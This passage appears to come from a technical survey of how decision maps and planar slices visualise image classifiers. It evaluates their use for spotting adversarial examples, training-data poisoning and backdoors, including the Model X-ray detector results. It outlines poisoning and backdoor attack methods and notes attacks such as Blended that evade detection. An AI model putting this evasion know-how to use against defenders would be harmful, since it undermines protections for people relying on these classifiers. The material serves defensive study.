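Their other slices show that a plane can miss nearby errors. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network gave the correct class a probability of 99.9995%, yet an attack found an error 0.12 away. On a slice through the same image and two of its noise errors, the boundary didn't seem to come near the image. On the ImageNet slice, which went through a photograph of a panda, the adversarial error was 0.189 from the original. A different attack found an error 0.024 away that the slice didn't show.

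One slice contained both an adversarial image and an ordinary test image that the network had misclassified without any attack. The network classified both as "elephant", and they lay in the same connected region. The adversarial image was farther from the centre, because Ford and colleagues had allowed this attack to make large changes as long as the picture still looked similar. On this slice, it would therefore have been wrong to assume that the image nearer the centre was the adversarial one.

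Plots can also hide distances. *DeepAdversaries* applies church windows to a classifier of galaxy images and rescales both axes for each image to run from −1 to 1, which the paper notes makes plots of different images difficult to compare. A reader can see which class lies in which direction, but not whether one image is closer to a boundary than another.

Later authors have mostly used church windows to compare defences. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) adds a "dustbin" class for inputs that don't belong to any real class. It shows four windows for each adversarial direction, each with a different random second axis, which is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on one choice of axis. The dustbin class filled the areas where the ordinary network had given wrong answers. But the adversarial directions all came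 from attacks on the ordinary network, so the windows don't show what an attacker would find by attacking the defended one.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) takes both axes of its plot from the gradient. The first is the average gradient over ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and the second is the part of the original gradient perpendicular to that average. The network then classifies a 41-by-41 grid of inputs. A defender with the weights and the correct label could draw this plot without an adversarial example, so it is more practical than the original church windows. The paper uses it to compare defences such as image compression and adversarial training, not to find attacks.

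### An adversarial example in DeepView

DeepView arranges a whole set of images by their pixels and the classifier's predictions, so it doesn't need a known adversarial direction. Schulz and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-20, a fairly small network that classified 91.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They picked 300 test images at random and added one adversarial example made with the fast gradient sign method. Each image appeared as a point in the colour of its original label, with a cross in another colour if the network classified it differently. The background showed the network's predictions for inputs between the images.

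The adversarial example was a picture of a ship that the network classified as a car. On the map, it lay in a small patch of "car" inside the "ship" region. Schulz and colleagues zoomed in and used the inverse projection to produce images from several positions around it. Four of these images looked much the same:

| Position | Network's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Just outside the patch | Ship | 100% |
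| Inside the patch | Car | 66% |
| Inside the patch | Car | 100% |
| Just outside the patch | Ship | 99% |

They concluded that there was a pocket of the "car" class whose images still looked like natural ships to a person. The four images are strong evidence for part of this claim, because anyone could feed them to the network and its classification does change between them, even if the map is distorted. It is harder to tell from a flat map whether "ship" also surrounds the pocket in image space.

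However, the demonstration was a very easy test of detection. Schulz and colleagues had made the adversarial example, included it in the data for the map and marked it with an extra-large circle. They didn't show the map to anyone who was unaware of the attack. They also didn't publish the same map without the adversarial example, which would have shown whether the patch of "car" was there anyway.

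Another position on the map, in a region that Schulz and colleagues call "pocket-like", produced an image of a ship with an intense blue area above it. The network classified it as a plane with 43% probability, and they suggest that the blue area may be the reason. A third position produced an image that looked like a bird, which the network classified as a ship with 100% probability. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to poorly tuned boundaries. One class had a particularly tangled outline, and it was also the class on which the network was least accurate, at 83.2%.

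With an accuracy of 91.7%, the network should misclassify about 25 of 300 ordinary test images, and each of these may also sit in a patch of the wrong colour. If only one in five did, the map would have five false alarms, which are islands around ordinary errors, and one island around the adversarial example. Schulz and colleagues don't report the actual number of false alarms, but they say that the network treats several points in a special way and present the adversarial example as one of them.

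The shape of an island may also depend on the surface the map shows. Wang and colleagues tried 5,000 settings of the adjustable surface in their *LCIP* maps and measured how much the input behind each pixel varied. In some areas it hardly changed, but in others the same pixel could represent very different inputs. An island in one of these variable areas would be weak evidence, because another setting might remove it. DeepView has no such control, and Schulz and colleagues show a single map.

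*First line of defense* (2024) uses DeepView with many more adversarial examples, showing 300 adversarial test images on two networks, an ordinary one and one with a specially designed first layer. The ordinary network got most of the images wrong, and its regions were scattered across the map. The other network made far fewer mistakes. The paper also includes maps of only clean images for comparison. But every image in the attacked maps is adversarial, so they don't test whether a reader could find an adversarial image among ordinary ones. Some of the scatter is also expected, because DeepView places images partly by the network's answers, and most of the ordinary network's answers were wrong.

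Plots of a network's internal features suggest that adversarial examples don't always form islands. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) plots CIFAR-10 images by the values in the last layer before the network's output. It uses a version of UMAP that can add new images to an existing layout, so the adversarial images don't affect the positions of the clean ones. The clean images form a cluster for each class, with vehicles on one side and animals on the other. Many adversarial images of aeroplanes land above the aeroplane cluster, where clean images are sparse. This is closer to another of the positions Feinman and colleagues described, far from the real data of any class.

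Images altered with the fast gradient sign method occupied different parts of the clusters from images altered with an iterative version of it, so someone who had learned to recognise one attack on such a plot might miss the other. The paper marks the adversarial images in black, so its readers did not have to identify them unaided.

### A backdoor in DeepView

For their second demonstration, Schulz and colleagues trained a four-layer network on Fashion-MNIST. They followed Gu and colleagues' poisoning method, but put the trigger only on images of one class. The network still classified 90% of clean test images correctly. They infer that the poisoning would be hard to notice from accuracy alone. They don't give the accuracy of the same network without the poisoning, but the inference is plausible because accuracy fell only slightly in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

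They then drew a map of 600 test images, 20 of which carried the trigger, and looked for signs of the backdoor. Most of the layout made sense, with the different kinds of shoe grouped in the lower right corner and T-shirts overlapping with shirts at the top. But some points in the "trouser" colour were unexpectedly close to the bags. Images produced from the main trouser cluster showed normal trousers, while those produced from the points near the bags showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner. The network classified these bags as trousers with 100% probability.

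This demonstration is better than the one with the ship because someone could follow its procedure without knowing the trigger. The reader notices two classes that shouldn't be neighbours, looks at images from the area between them, and finds a pattern the images share. The last step matters most because two classes can be close together on a map for many reasons. A row of bags with the same mark in the same corner, all classified as trousers, is hard to explain without a backdoor.

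The clue was that trousers and bags were close together on the map, not that there was an island or a target class surrounding all the others. Noticing it depended on the reader's knowledge of clothes. If the attacker had instead made the network classify marked T-shirts as shirts, the two classes would have overlapped anyway, and the same reader might have seen nothing odd. Schulz and colleagues tried only one pair of classes, and they already knew about the backdoor when they called the closeness unexpected. They also didn't draw a map for a clean network, so the paper doesn't show whether trousers and bags would have been farther apart without the backdoor.

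The biggest limitation is that the 20 marked images were already in the data. DeepView would be unlikely to produce the corner pattern without them to blend, so the procedure would probably fail for a defender who has only a finished model and a few clean images. The demonstration better fits a defender who has the poisoned training set, or the operator of a working model who keeps the images that people submit, because in either case some of the images may carry the trigger.

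Even then, a simpler check might be enough: an ordinary table of true labels against predictions. If the classes were equally common, the other 580 images would include about 58 bags. With the 20 marked bags added, the table would show the network classifying about a quarter of all bags as trousers. The map would be more useful if the true labels were missing or came from the attacker, because the reader could still look at the pictures and see bags among the trousers.

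Schulz and colleagues describe their results as "exemplary findings" and say that the method gives insight into a model and its data, but they don't claim to have built a detector. The two cases support their description.

*SABRE-FL* (2025) plots clean images and their poisoned copies using features from a backdoored model's image encoder, and the two groups are clearly separated. The plot shows points but no decision regions. The separation supports the idea that a change too faint for a person to see can still be obvious in a model's features, and the paper builds a numerical defence on this idea.

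### Mislabelled points near the boundaries

Machado and colleagues used decision maps to study availability poisoning with mislabelled training points, which involves no backdoor. They began with a handwritten-digit classifier with 5,000 training images. They chose ten positions in a part of the map near a boundary, turned them into images with the inverse projection, gave the images a wrong label and retrained the classifier. The map changed visibly. In one case the region for "9" grew until it separated two other regions.

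In a further trial, they added 100 mislabelled points in an area where their sensitivity layer predicted little effect, and the map barely changed. This suggests that retraining alone doesn't redraw this classifier's map, so the earlier changes probably came from the ten wrong labels. It also means that a defender can't judge the amount of poisoned data from the size of the change, because ten bad points had a large effect and 100 had almost none.

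The main case study used ciFAIR, a version of the CIFAR images without duplicates. An existing network turned each image into a list of 4,096 numbers, and Machado and colleagues trained a small classifier on 5,000 of these lists. To make the poisoned points, they took map pixels close to a boundary and ran them through the inverse projection. They labelled them all class 0 and added either 100 or 250 of them to the training data.

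| Points added | Average accuracy over the ten classes | Accuracy on class 0 | Largest fall in any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 83.1% | – |
| 100 (2%) | 86.4% | 79.4% | 3.7 points |
| 250 (5%) | 85.5% | 86.8% | 5.8 points |

Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.2 percentage points. On the map, new areas of class 0 appeared and other regions changed shape. Oddly, accuracy for class 0 fell with 100 poisoned points but rose with 250. Machado and colleagues suggest that this may be because some of the added points really resembled class 0, or because training results vary somewhat anyway.

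If one class can differ by more than seven points between two poisoned models, some of the differences between the maps before and after the attack may be ordinary variation, like the disagreements that Somepalli and colleagues found between clean networks. The paper doesn't include a map of the ciFAIR classifier after retraining on clean data, which would have shown how much of the change was due to the poisoning.

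Machado and colleagues then took the defender's side. Their defender has a trusted old data set and a new batch of points that may be poisoned. To place a new point x on the map, the defender searches for the position z that minimises

‖P⁻¹(z) − x‖²,

the squared distance between x and the input that the map assigns to z. On the plain map, most of the poisoned points appeared near the boundaries, but some seemed to be a safe distance away. The layer that estimates the distance in image space showed that these were very close to a boundary too. The plain map alone would have made some of the poisoned points look harmless, so the extra layer clearly helped.

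The result is weaker evidence of detection because the attacker had used the same kind of map to create the points. If the attacker makes a point x = P⁻¹(p) from pixel p and the defender uses the same inverse projection, then z = p gives a distance of 0, and a successful search can return the point to its original pixel. The attacker chose pixels near a boundary, so it is unsurprising that the defender found the points there. An attacker who mislabelled ordinary photographs would have no reason to stay near the boundaries or on the surface that the map shows.

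Clean data can look similar, because ambiguous images tend to lie near boundaries. A company that deliberately collects examples that are hard for its classifier would receive many of them. The classifier in the case study misclassified about 12% of the test images, so some of the clean points must also have been near a boundary or on the wrong side of one. The defender's pictures show only the new batch, all of it poisoned, and Machado and colleagues don't count how many clean points would have looked equally suspicious.

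They acknowledge much of this. They call the scenario simplified and assume that the defender already has the information to decide whether to suspect poisoning, for example by ruling out a natural change in the data. They describe that decision as "out of our scope". They also leave to future work a controlled study of whether the maps help people in practice. Their stronger claim is that an attacker can use the maps to choose points that damage accuracy. The fall in accuracy gives this some support, but they don't compare it with the effect of points chosen at random.

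*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for finding out which data points are easy to attack and how much effort an attack would take. The user loads a two-class classifier, picks a data point whose classification should change, and runs a poisoning attack on it. The tool then shows the user which points were inserted by drawing them in darker colours than the real data. In the paper's spam-filter example, one target required 40% fewer insertions than another but did less damage to the filter.

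The same example shows that poisoned points may be hard to identify from their positions alone. The inserted e-mails overlapped heavily with the real ones, and spam and legitimate e-mails also overlapped with each other. The tool shows the inserted e-mails in a darker colour, but a defender would have to find them without this colour difference.

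## How accurately the maps depict the classifier

The inverse projection can make a decision map misleading in two ways. The input behind a pixel may differ from the real image that belongs there, and the inputs together may give a poor picture of the classifier as a whole. Researchers have measured both problems, and their results limit what can be concluded from a small island.

### DeepView's scores on its own maps

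Schulz and colleagues scored the layout of their DeepView map of CIFAR-10 by neighbour agreement. For each image, they predicted the class that the network gave to most of its five nearest neighbours on the map. The score is the share of these predictions that match the network's class for the image itself. DeepView scored 96.3%. Ordinary UMAP, which arranged the images by pixel distance, scored 18.3%, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

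The layout therefore follows the network's predictions closely. But DeepView's distance formula already pushes apart images that the network classifies differently, so the high score mostly confirms that the method works as its designers intended. It doesn't show that neighbours on the map are close together in image space.

To test the inverse projection, they measured label agreement, which is how often the network assigns the same label to an image x and to its reconstruction P⁻¹(P(x)). They built the map from 210 of the 300 images (70%) and held out the other 90. Agreement was 99.5% on the images used to build the map, which corresponds to one mismatch, and 83.3% on the held-out images, which corresponds to 15. On the Fashion-MNIST map, the scores were 98.6% and 95.0%, respectively.

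The held-out score matters more for judging an island, because most pixels on a map have no image plotted at them. On the CIFAR-10 map, about one new image in six would land on the wrong colour. With only 90 held-out images, the true agreement could plausibly be between 74% and 90%. Held-out images also tend to land near other images, so agreement may be lower in the emptier parts of the map.

A large region can be identified despite this error rate. If 30 held-out images fall in a region and 25 of them have its class, the region is clearly there. A small island may contain one image or none, which leaves little to check it against. Its hundreds of pixels are not independent evidence, because neighbouring pixels usually represent nearly the same input and tend to be wrong together.

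In the ship demonstration, the colour at the adversarial example's position is probably right if that image was used to build the map. The outline of the patch is much less certain because it runs through the gaps between images.

### Round trips on three kinds of map

Schulz and colleagues tested only their own method, DeepView. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, Wang, Machado and Telea compared it with DBM and SDBM on four real data sets. They trained four classifiers on each data set: logistic regression, a random forest of 200 decision trees, a small neural network and a support vector machine. DeepView was too slow to run with the support vector machine, so they produced 44 maps instead of 48.

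They reused label agreement and added two scores that also cover pixels without images. Map consistency is the share of pixels p for which

f(P⁻¹(P(P⁻¹(p)))) = f(P⁻¹(p)).

The right-hand side is the pixel's colour. For the left-hand side, the program projects the pixel's input back onto the plane, possibly to a different position, and turns that position into a second input. The pixel is consistent if the classifier gives both inputs the same class.

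Round-trip stability, called class stability in the paper, is measured by repeating the round trip up to ten times and counting how many trips the class stays the same. The score is the average count across pixels divided by ten. If the class lasts ten trips at two pixels and four at a third, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8.

A high value on either score does not prove that a map is accurate. An inverse projection that returned the same image for every pixel would be perfectly consistent, but its map would show almost nothing about the classifier. A low score is more informative, because it shows that the projection and its inverse give conflicting positions for an input. Both scores require a projection that can place new inputs, which rules out ordinary t-SNE.

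No method won throughout:

| Data set | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | Phone-sensor readings from six activities, 561 values each | SDBM and DeepView about equal, DBM slightly behind |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 784 pixels each | DBM best |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, 784 pixels each | SDBM best; DeepView close at the images but much worse at the pixels between them |
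| Reuters | News reports on six topics, 5,000 word features each | DeepView best; DBM failed |

The Fashion-MNIST result is a reason for caution about DeepView, because the map agreed well with the classifier at the images but not in the gaps between them. This matters less for the backdoor that Schulz and colleagues found on the same kind of data, because they relied on the positions of real images rather than the colours between them. An island that contains no images has weaker support because it depends only on those colours.

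Wang, Machado and Telea also found that DeepView's scores differed noticeably between training and test images, which fits the drop from 99.5% to 83.3%. On an easy synthetic dataset with five well-separated classes, all three methods scored 100% at the test points, but SDBM's map had larger unstable areas than the others and DeepView's had visible breaks. The comparison left out convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers, so its results may not apply exactly to the networks in the attack demonstrations.

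### Signatures and islands without data

SDBM, DeepView and DBM produced differently shaped regions for the same classifiers, so at least some of the differences came from the methods. SDBM produced long, star-like regions that spread out from the centre, and DeepView produced separate blobs with breaks in their borders. DBM's regions were less regular and included islands that contained no data. Wang, Machado and Telea could not tell from the pictures whether these islands existed in the classifier or were artefacts.

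The stability scores help somewhat. Wang, Machado and Telea coloured each pixel by its stability and found that most of the large unstable zones on the DBM maps were in places without data. Many pixels in these zones changed class on the first round trip. But pixels near a border also tend to be unstable, because a small displacement can carry them across it. Every pixel in a small island is near a border, so low stability is weaker evidence that a small island is an artefact than it is for a large region without data, where it is good evidence.

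DeepView had an artefact that a defender could mistake for a backdoor. On some maps, including those of the random forest and the neural network for handwritten digits, one class formed a background around the blobs of the others. Pixels in this background were more prone to round-trip errors. Nobody had planted a backdoor in the digit classifiers, yet Su and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their slices of backdoored models, where the target class surrounds the rest. The artefact can't explain their slices, because a planar slice has no inverse projection, but the same pattern on a DeepView map would be poor evidence of an attack.

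Two maps can also differ because of ordinary differences between the classifiers. Wang, Machado and Telea drew maps for four neural networks of different sizes and designs. The maps were broadly similar, but the more complex networks had more complex boundaries. On the sensor data, one class's region extended into the space between two others as the networks got larger. If a defender compares a large suspect model with a small clean one, the suspect's map may look more complex just because the model is larger.

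### One surface in a much larger space

A map can have the right colour at every real image and still mislead, because it shows only a thin part of the input space. Wang, Machado and Telea showed this with six clusters of points in three dimensions, where they could plot the input that each pixel represented. For all three methods, these inputs formed a surface connecting the clusters, and the map contained no information about the classifier above or below that surface.

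Wang and Telea (2024) tested whether the same is true in higher dimensions in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. They estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when it is bent in three-dimensional space. For each of 5,000 handwritten digits, they applied PCA to the 120 nearest neighbours and counted how many directions it took to account for more than 95% of the variation. If the four largest directions accounted for 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the count would be 3, because the first three add up to 96%.

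| Handwritten digits | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Original images | 53.33 |
| After a DBM round trip | 3.85 |
| After an SDBM round trip | 1.96 |
| After a DeepView round trip | 6.02 |

The figure of 53 is probably too high, since earlier studies gave estimates between 13 and 33 for the digits. But even 13 is more than twice DeepView's 6.02, so most of the variation among the images is lost in the round trip whichever estimate is right.

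The inputs behind the pixels had an even lower estimated dimension, exactly 2 almost everywhere for DBM and SDBM and 2.20 on average for DeepView. DeepView's estimates were higher close to the data, up to 9 on the sensor readings, but fell to about 2 when Wang and Telea zoomed in with a finer grid. A higher-resolution map therefore doesn't cover more of the space.

Wang and Telea note that some curves and surfaces twist so much that they fill a space with more dimensions. An inverse projection could in principle do the same, which would let a flat picture show more than a surface. Whether existing ones do so had to be measured, and none of the three tested came close.

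It follows that the boundary on a map is only the line where this one surface cuts the real boundary. If the surface is curved, that line can form an island even though the classifier has none. Take a classifier of three-dimensional points that answers "car" whenever the third value is above 1, and "ship" otherwise. Its boundary is a flat plane, and each class has a single region that extends without limit. Now suppose that the inverse projection turns the map position (u, v) into

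P⁻¹(u, v) = (u, v, 1.5·exp(−u² − v²)).

This surface is nearly flat except for a bump in the middle. The third value exceeds 1 only where u² + v² is below ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The map therefore shows a round "car" region with a radius of about 0.64, surrounded by "ship". Every pixel has the correct colour for its input, but "ship" doesn't surround "car" in the input space, where the boundary between them is flat and the bump crosses it.

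A map can also show separate decision regions as connected. Wang and Telea trained a decision tree on three measurements of two iris species and plotted its actual regions in three dimensions. One species had two separate regions. The DBM map showed the split, but the SDBM and DeepView maps did not, because their surfaces passed through the space differently.

In the same experiment, Wang and Telea compared six classifiers, and they concede that the maps capture some global properties of the boundaries quite well. In three dimensions, the support vector machine, logistic regression and neural network had smooth boundaries, while the decision tree, random forest and nearest-neighbour classifier had rougher ones. The two-dimensional maps showed the same difference. A map can therefore give a fair impression of how rough a classifier's boundaries are overall and still be wrong about a particular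 island.

A year later, Wang and Telea (2025) repeated their iris experiment with six methods in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* and reported less favourable results. DeepView and iLAMP drew complex boundaries for classifiers whose real boundaries were smooth. They also drew disconnected regions for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a flat plane, so the extra regions must have come from the shape of the surface. None of the six methods showed the decision tree's split. DBM had shown it in the earlier experiment, where it used UMAP as its projection, but this time it used multidimensional scaling. The change of projection is the most likely reason the split disappeared.

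### What the remedies fix

Machado and colleagues' extra layers show where a map is unreliable but don't change the map. On their map of handwritten digits, the layer for space expansion showed three areas of strong stretching, where neighbouring pixels represent very different inputs. One was deep inside the region of a single class, where it did no harm. The other two were close to borders, whose exact position could therefore be misleading. The shape of an island in such an area may also be a result of the stretching.

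The boundary-distance layer estimates how far an attacker would have to move an input in image space to change its predicted class, but only for inputs on the surface. Neither this layer nor the other one can show a small decision region that the surface doesn't pass through.

Another remedy is to pick a better inverse projection. In the six-method comparison, Wang and Telea found a trade-off between smoothness and accuracy. DBM and SDBM produce smooth surfaces that don't pass very close to all the images. DeepView and iLAMP produce surfaces that stay much closer to the images but consist of many nearly flat pieces with sharp creases or gaps between them. A method that combines UMAP with radial basis functions (RBF) falls in between, with a surface that passes exactly through every known image and is fairly smooth elsewhere.

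The sixth method was an early version of Blumberg and colleagues' multilateration technique. Its reconstructions of handwritten digits were essentially noise, with an average squared error of about 619,000, compared with 0.029 to 0.053 for DBM, SDBM and DeepView. It had the highest intrinsic dimension of the four only because of this noise, so covering more dimensions is no advantage if the inputs no longer resemble images.

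Wang and Telea also changed how they counted dimensions, including only directions that account for at least 1% of the variation. The digits had 20.04 dimensions by this count before the round trip, and 4.71 after it with DBM, 2.47 with SDBM and 7.60 with DeepView. These figures also show a large loss, though they aren't comparable with the 2024 ones.

The comparison also shows that label agreement at known images does not detect islands between those images. Both iLAMP and RBF return every known image exactly, so they would score 100% by construction, yet iLAMP had the most broken surface of all.

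Wang and Telea recommend the smoother methods because their maps are easier to interpret. This is sensible advice for understanding a classifier in general, but less clearly right for finding attacks, because a smooth surface may miss an adversarial example and leave it off the map. However, a surface that stays close to every image may produce islands that aren't real.

Wang and colleagues' work on LCIP illustrates the dilemma. In one experiment, a layout of handwritten digits placed a single "2" between the clusters of "4" and "6", far from the other twos. At a point close to it, iLAMP and RBF produced a "2", while LCIP and the neural network used in DBM produced a "6". Wang and colleagues count this resistance to outliers as an advantage of LCIP. A defender might consider it a drawback, because an adversarial example can be this kind of outlier.

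LCIP addresses the problem of the fixed surface by letting the user move it. Without adjustment, its inputs had an intrinsic dimension of about 2, like those of the other methods. When Wang and colleagues pulled the surface towards one target image in 50 small steps and analysed all the resulting inputs together, the dimension rose to about 3. They expect it to rise further with more targets, to roughly the number of targets. Moving the surface improves coverage, but the dimension was still far below that of the digits, and the user has to choose where to move the surface.

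On held-out images, the reconstructions were about as accurate as those of the older methods. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, they were more accurate when LCIP computed the code from the held-out image itself instead of interpolating it from other images. A defender who already has a suspicious image could compute the code from that image to bring the surface closer to it.

However, a realistic reconstruction does not show that an input is close to real data. Wang and colleagues showed 15 people ten real photographs of animal faces and ten generated with LCIP, and asked which were which. Only 39.67% of the answers were right, which is worse than guessing. The study was about editing images, but its result means that a defender can't validate an island just by looking at the image reconstructed from it.

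### How to check an island

These results suggest a way to check an island in steps that rely less and less on the map. A defender can start by running the classifier on the real images near the island, using the originals because a reconstruction may get a different class. If an original inside the island gets the island's class, the island is real at that point, though the image may be an ordinary misclassification. If the originals all get the surrounding class, the map has the wrong colour there.

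Images not used to build the map are a better test of its accuracy than the images used to build it, which most methods reproduce almost perfectly. If no real image lies in the island, the defender can save the input at its middle and use that in the remaining checks.

The next step is to redraw the map with other random seeds, other selections of images and at least one other method. DBM and SDBM are convenient for this because they can be up to a thousand times faster than DeepView, and *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a way to speed up map-making further. The island may move when the map is redrawn, so the defender should look for the saved input rather than the old position. The defender can also compare the suspect model with a clean one on the same DBM or SDBM layout.

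An island that appears with only one seed or one method is probably an artefact, but not certainly, because a new surface can miss a real feature, as the decision tree shows. An island that reappears every time is stronger evidence of a real feature, especially if the methods work differently. Its reappearance in ten maps made with the same method and images would be weak evidence. Wang and Telea cite earlier research in which DBM and SDBM maps changed little after small changes to the training data, so a stable picture may only show that the method is stable.

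The last check is to measure distance in image space, which no longer involves the map. Let x be a real image of the surrounding class and y the saved input from the island. The defender classifies inputs along the straight line

x + t·(y − x), with t running from 0 to 1,

and notes where the class first changes. This requires only hard labels. Suppose that x and y are CIFAR-10 images 12 apart, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the class changes at t = 0.1, there is a boundary no more than 1.2 from the real image. That is within reach of a typical attack, which covers about 1.7, although the defender should also check that no single value has changed by more than 8/255.

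If the class instead changes only at t = 0.9, the boundary on this line is 10.8 away, more than six times as far as such an attack would reach. A defender with the model's weights should then run DeepFool from x, because a boundary in another direction may be closer. If DeepFool finds one 0.5 away, the real image is easy to attack because of that boundary, not because of the island on the map.

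## Experiments comparing clean and backdoored models

A buyer who worries that a finished model may have a backdoor often has no particular island to check. Su and colleagues designed Model X-ray for this situation. It uses planar slices and computes a score from them, so a viewer doesn't have to judge the pictures. Their experiment on hundreds of clean and backdoored models is the main controlled test of whether backdoors change what such pictures show.

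Su and colleagues first compared slices of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Several classes shared the area in the clean models' slices, whereas the target class usually dominated those of the backdoored models. In some models, it held 80% to 90% of the area on average over 20 slices. When they made each of the ten classes the target in turn, the dominant class changed with the target. This is good evidence that planting the backdoor causes the pattern, because a class that the network tends to predict anyway, such as "frog" in the random-noise experiment, would have stayed dominant whichever target the attacker chose.

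### Turning the pictures into scores

To test a model, the defender draws 20 slices, each through three clean images picked at random, which takes 60 images. Each slice is a grid of 100 by 100 points in a window widened by a factor of 5. The model classifies every point, so the test needs 200,000 hard labels. Model X-ray then computes two scores for each slice and averages them over the 20.

The area score is the share of the slice that belongs to the classes of the three images. If the images show a frog, a ship and a dog, and those classes cover 20%, 15% and 10% of the slice, the score is 0.45. A low score is a sign that the model may have a backdoor.

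This score can make a backdoored model look safe when one of the three images belongs to the target class, because that class may cover most of the slice. If three different classes are picked at random from ten, 30% of slices include the target class. In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues therefore left out any class that covered more than half the slice. The published formula omits this rule, although the published paper still includes a test of the cutoff.

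The entropy score measures how evenly the classes share the slice. It is the Rényi entropy of order 10,

H = −(1/9) · ln( Σ p_c¹⁰ ),

where p_c is the share of the slice that class c covers, and the sum runs over all classes. A low score means that one class dominates. If one class covers 85% of the slice, the sum is about 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197, since the other classes add almost nothing, and H is about 0.18. If three classes cover 30% each and a fourth covers 10%, H is about 1.22. The threshold that Su and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 0.873, and a model with a score at or below it counts as backdoored.

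With an order as high as 10, the score depends almost entirely on p, the largest class's share of the area. The sum is at least p¹⁰ and at most p⁹, so H lies between ln(1/p) and (10/9)·ln(1/p). A score of 0.873 on a single slice therefore means that the largest class covers between 42% and 46% of the area.

Neither score measures shape, since shuffling the pixels of a slice would leave both unchanged. The experiments therefore test whether a backdoor changes how much area each class covers, but not whether the target class surrounds the others or whether a person could recognise a backdoor from an island. Using fewer slices or a coarser grid made the results slightly worse, but Su and colleagues never tried fewer than five slices, so the experiments don't show how reliable a single picture is.

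### The main experiment

Su and colleagues trained models on four data sets, using a different network for each. The data sets included CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet-10, which contains ten of the ImageNet classes. The networks were two sizes of PreActResNet (a variant of ResNet), a compact network called MobileNet-V3-Large and a vision transformer.

Each setting had 20 clean models and 20 models for each of seven attacks, for a total of 160 models per setting and 640 across the four settings. The models had different starting weights and random seeds, and the backdoored ones also had different target classes. The data-poisoning attacks altered 10% of the training images.

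| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| BadNets | Stamps a small visible pattern on some training images |
| SSBA | Hides a different faint pattern in each image |
| LF | Uses a trigger made of smooth, low-frequency changes |
| BPP | Uses a slight reduction in the number of colour levels as the trigger |
| TrojanNN | Designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly |
| LIRA | Learns an invisible trigger together with the model |
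| Blind | Changes the loss that the model minimises during training |

The experiments included three existing detectors for comparison. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that sends images into each class. MM-BD searches for an input that gives each class the largest possible lead over the others, and treats an unusually large lead as suspicious. MNTD trains a second classifier on 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored models to recognise backdoored models from their responses.

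This table gives the average AUROC over the seven attacks, with the lowest result for any attack in brackets:

| Setting | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | MM-BD | Entropy score | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.768 (0.535) | 0.603 (0.525) | 0.863 (0.697) | 0.890 (0.740) | 0.892 (0.747) |
| GTSRB, MobileNet-V3-Large | 0.890 (0.661) | 0.572 (0.460) | 0.743 (0.445) | 0.985 (0.942) | 0.978 (0.902) |
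| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.874 (0.700) | 0.582 (0.490) | 0.703 (0.552) | 0.911 (0.746) | 0.980 (0.900) |
| ImageNet-10, vision transformer | 0.872 (0.683) | 0.527 (0.323) | 0.207 (0.107) | 0.879 (0.725) | 0.944 (0.878) |

Both Model X-ray scores had a higher average than all three older detectors in every setting, despite needing less access to the model. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD require its weights, and MNTD requires its output probabilities. Neural Cleanse and MNTD also used 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10, while Model X-ray used 60. A Model X-ray test took 36.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about four minutes for Neural Cleanse and 75 seconds for MM-BD. MNTD took less than a tenth of a second per model, but only after about 12 hours of training.

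The lead was small on CIFAR-10 and depended on the attack. MM-BD beat both scores on LF, BPP and TrojanNN, and Neural Cleanse beat both on LF and BPP. Su and colleagues acknowledge that clean and backdoored models overlapped for these three attacks. The area score's lowest result was 0.747, for BPP, which means that it correctly ranked about 299 of the 400 possible pairs of a clean and a backdoored model. With only 20 models of each kind, the standard error of such a figure is about 0.08. The same 20 clean models were used for all seven attacks, so an unusual set of clean models would have affected the results for every attack.

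Some of the older detectors may have been weak baselines. MM-BD's average of 0.207 on ImageNet-10 is far below chance, and reversing its predictions would have raised the average to 0.793. Such a consistent reversal suggests that the method or its settings did not suit the vision transformer, so outperforming it there is weak evidence that a detector works well. MNTD scored close to chance in almost every test, even though Su and colleagues reported the best of five training runs. They attribute its poor results to differences between the attacks it was trained on and those in the test.

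A more serious problem is that some of the backdoored models were very inaccurate. Models backdoored with LIRA averaged 64.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.5% for clean models. The figures were 15.8% and 71.2% on CIFAR-100, and 12.9% and 90.4% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. A buyer would reject a traffic-sign model this inaccurate after trying it on a few photographs. Model X-ray's near-perfect scores on LIRA may therefore reflect general damage to the models rather than their backdoors. Blind reduced accuracy less, to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

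However, these two attacks don't account for the overall result. Over the other five, the area score averages 0.872 on CIFAR-10, 0.970 on GTSRB, 0.979 on CIFAR-100 and 0.934 on ImageNet-10. On CIFAR-10, those five attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The slices revealed many backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests would probably have missed.

### Attacks that the scores miss

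The averages cover seven attacks and exclude two that caused problems. One of these, Blended, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image and evades the entropy score. In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues wrote more broadly that Blended "can bypass our detection". They suggest that blending may not create a shortcut to the target class because the network has spare capacity.

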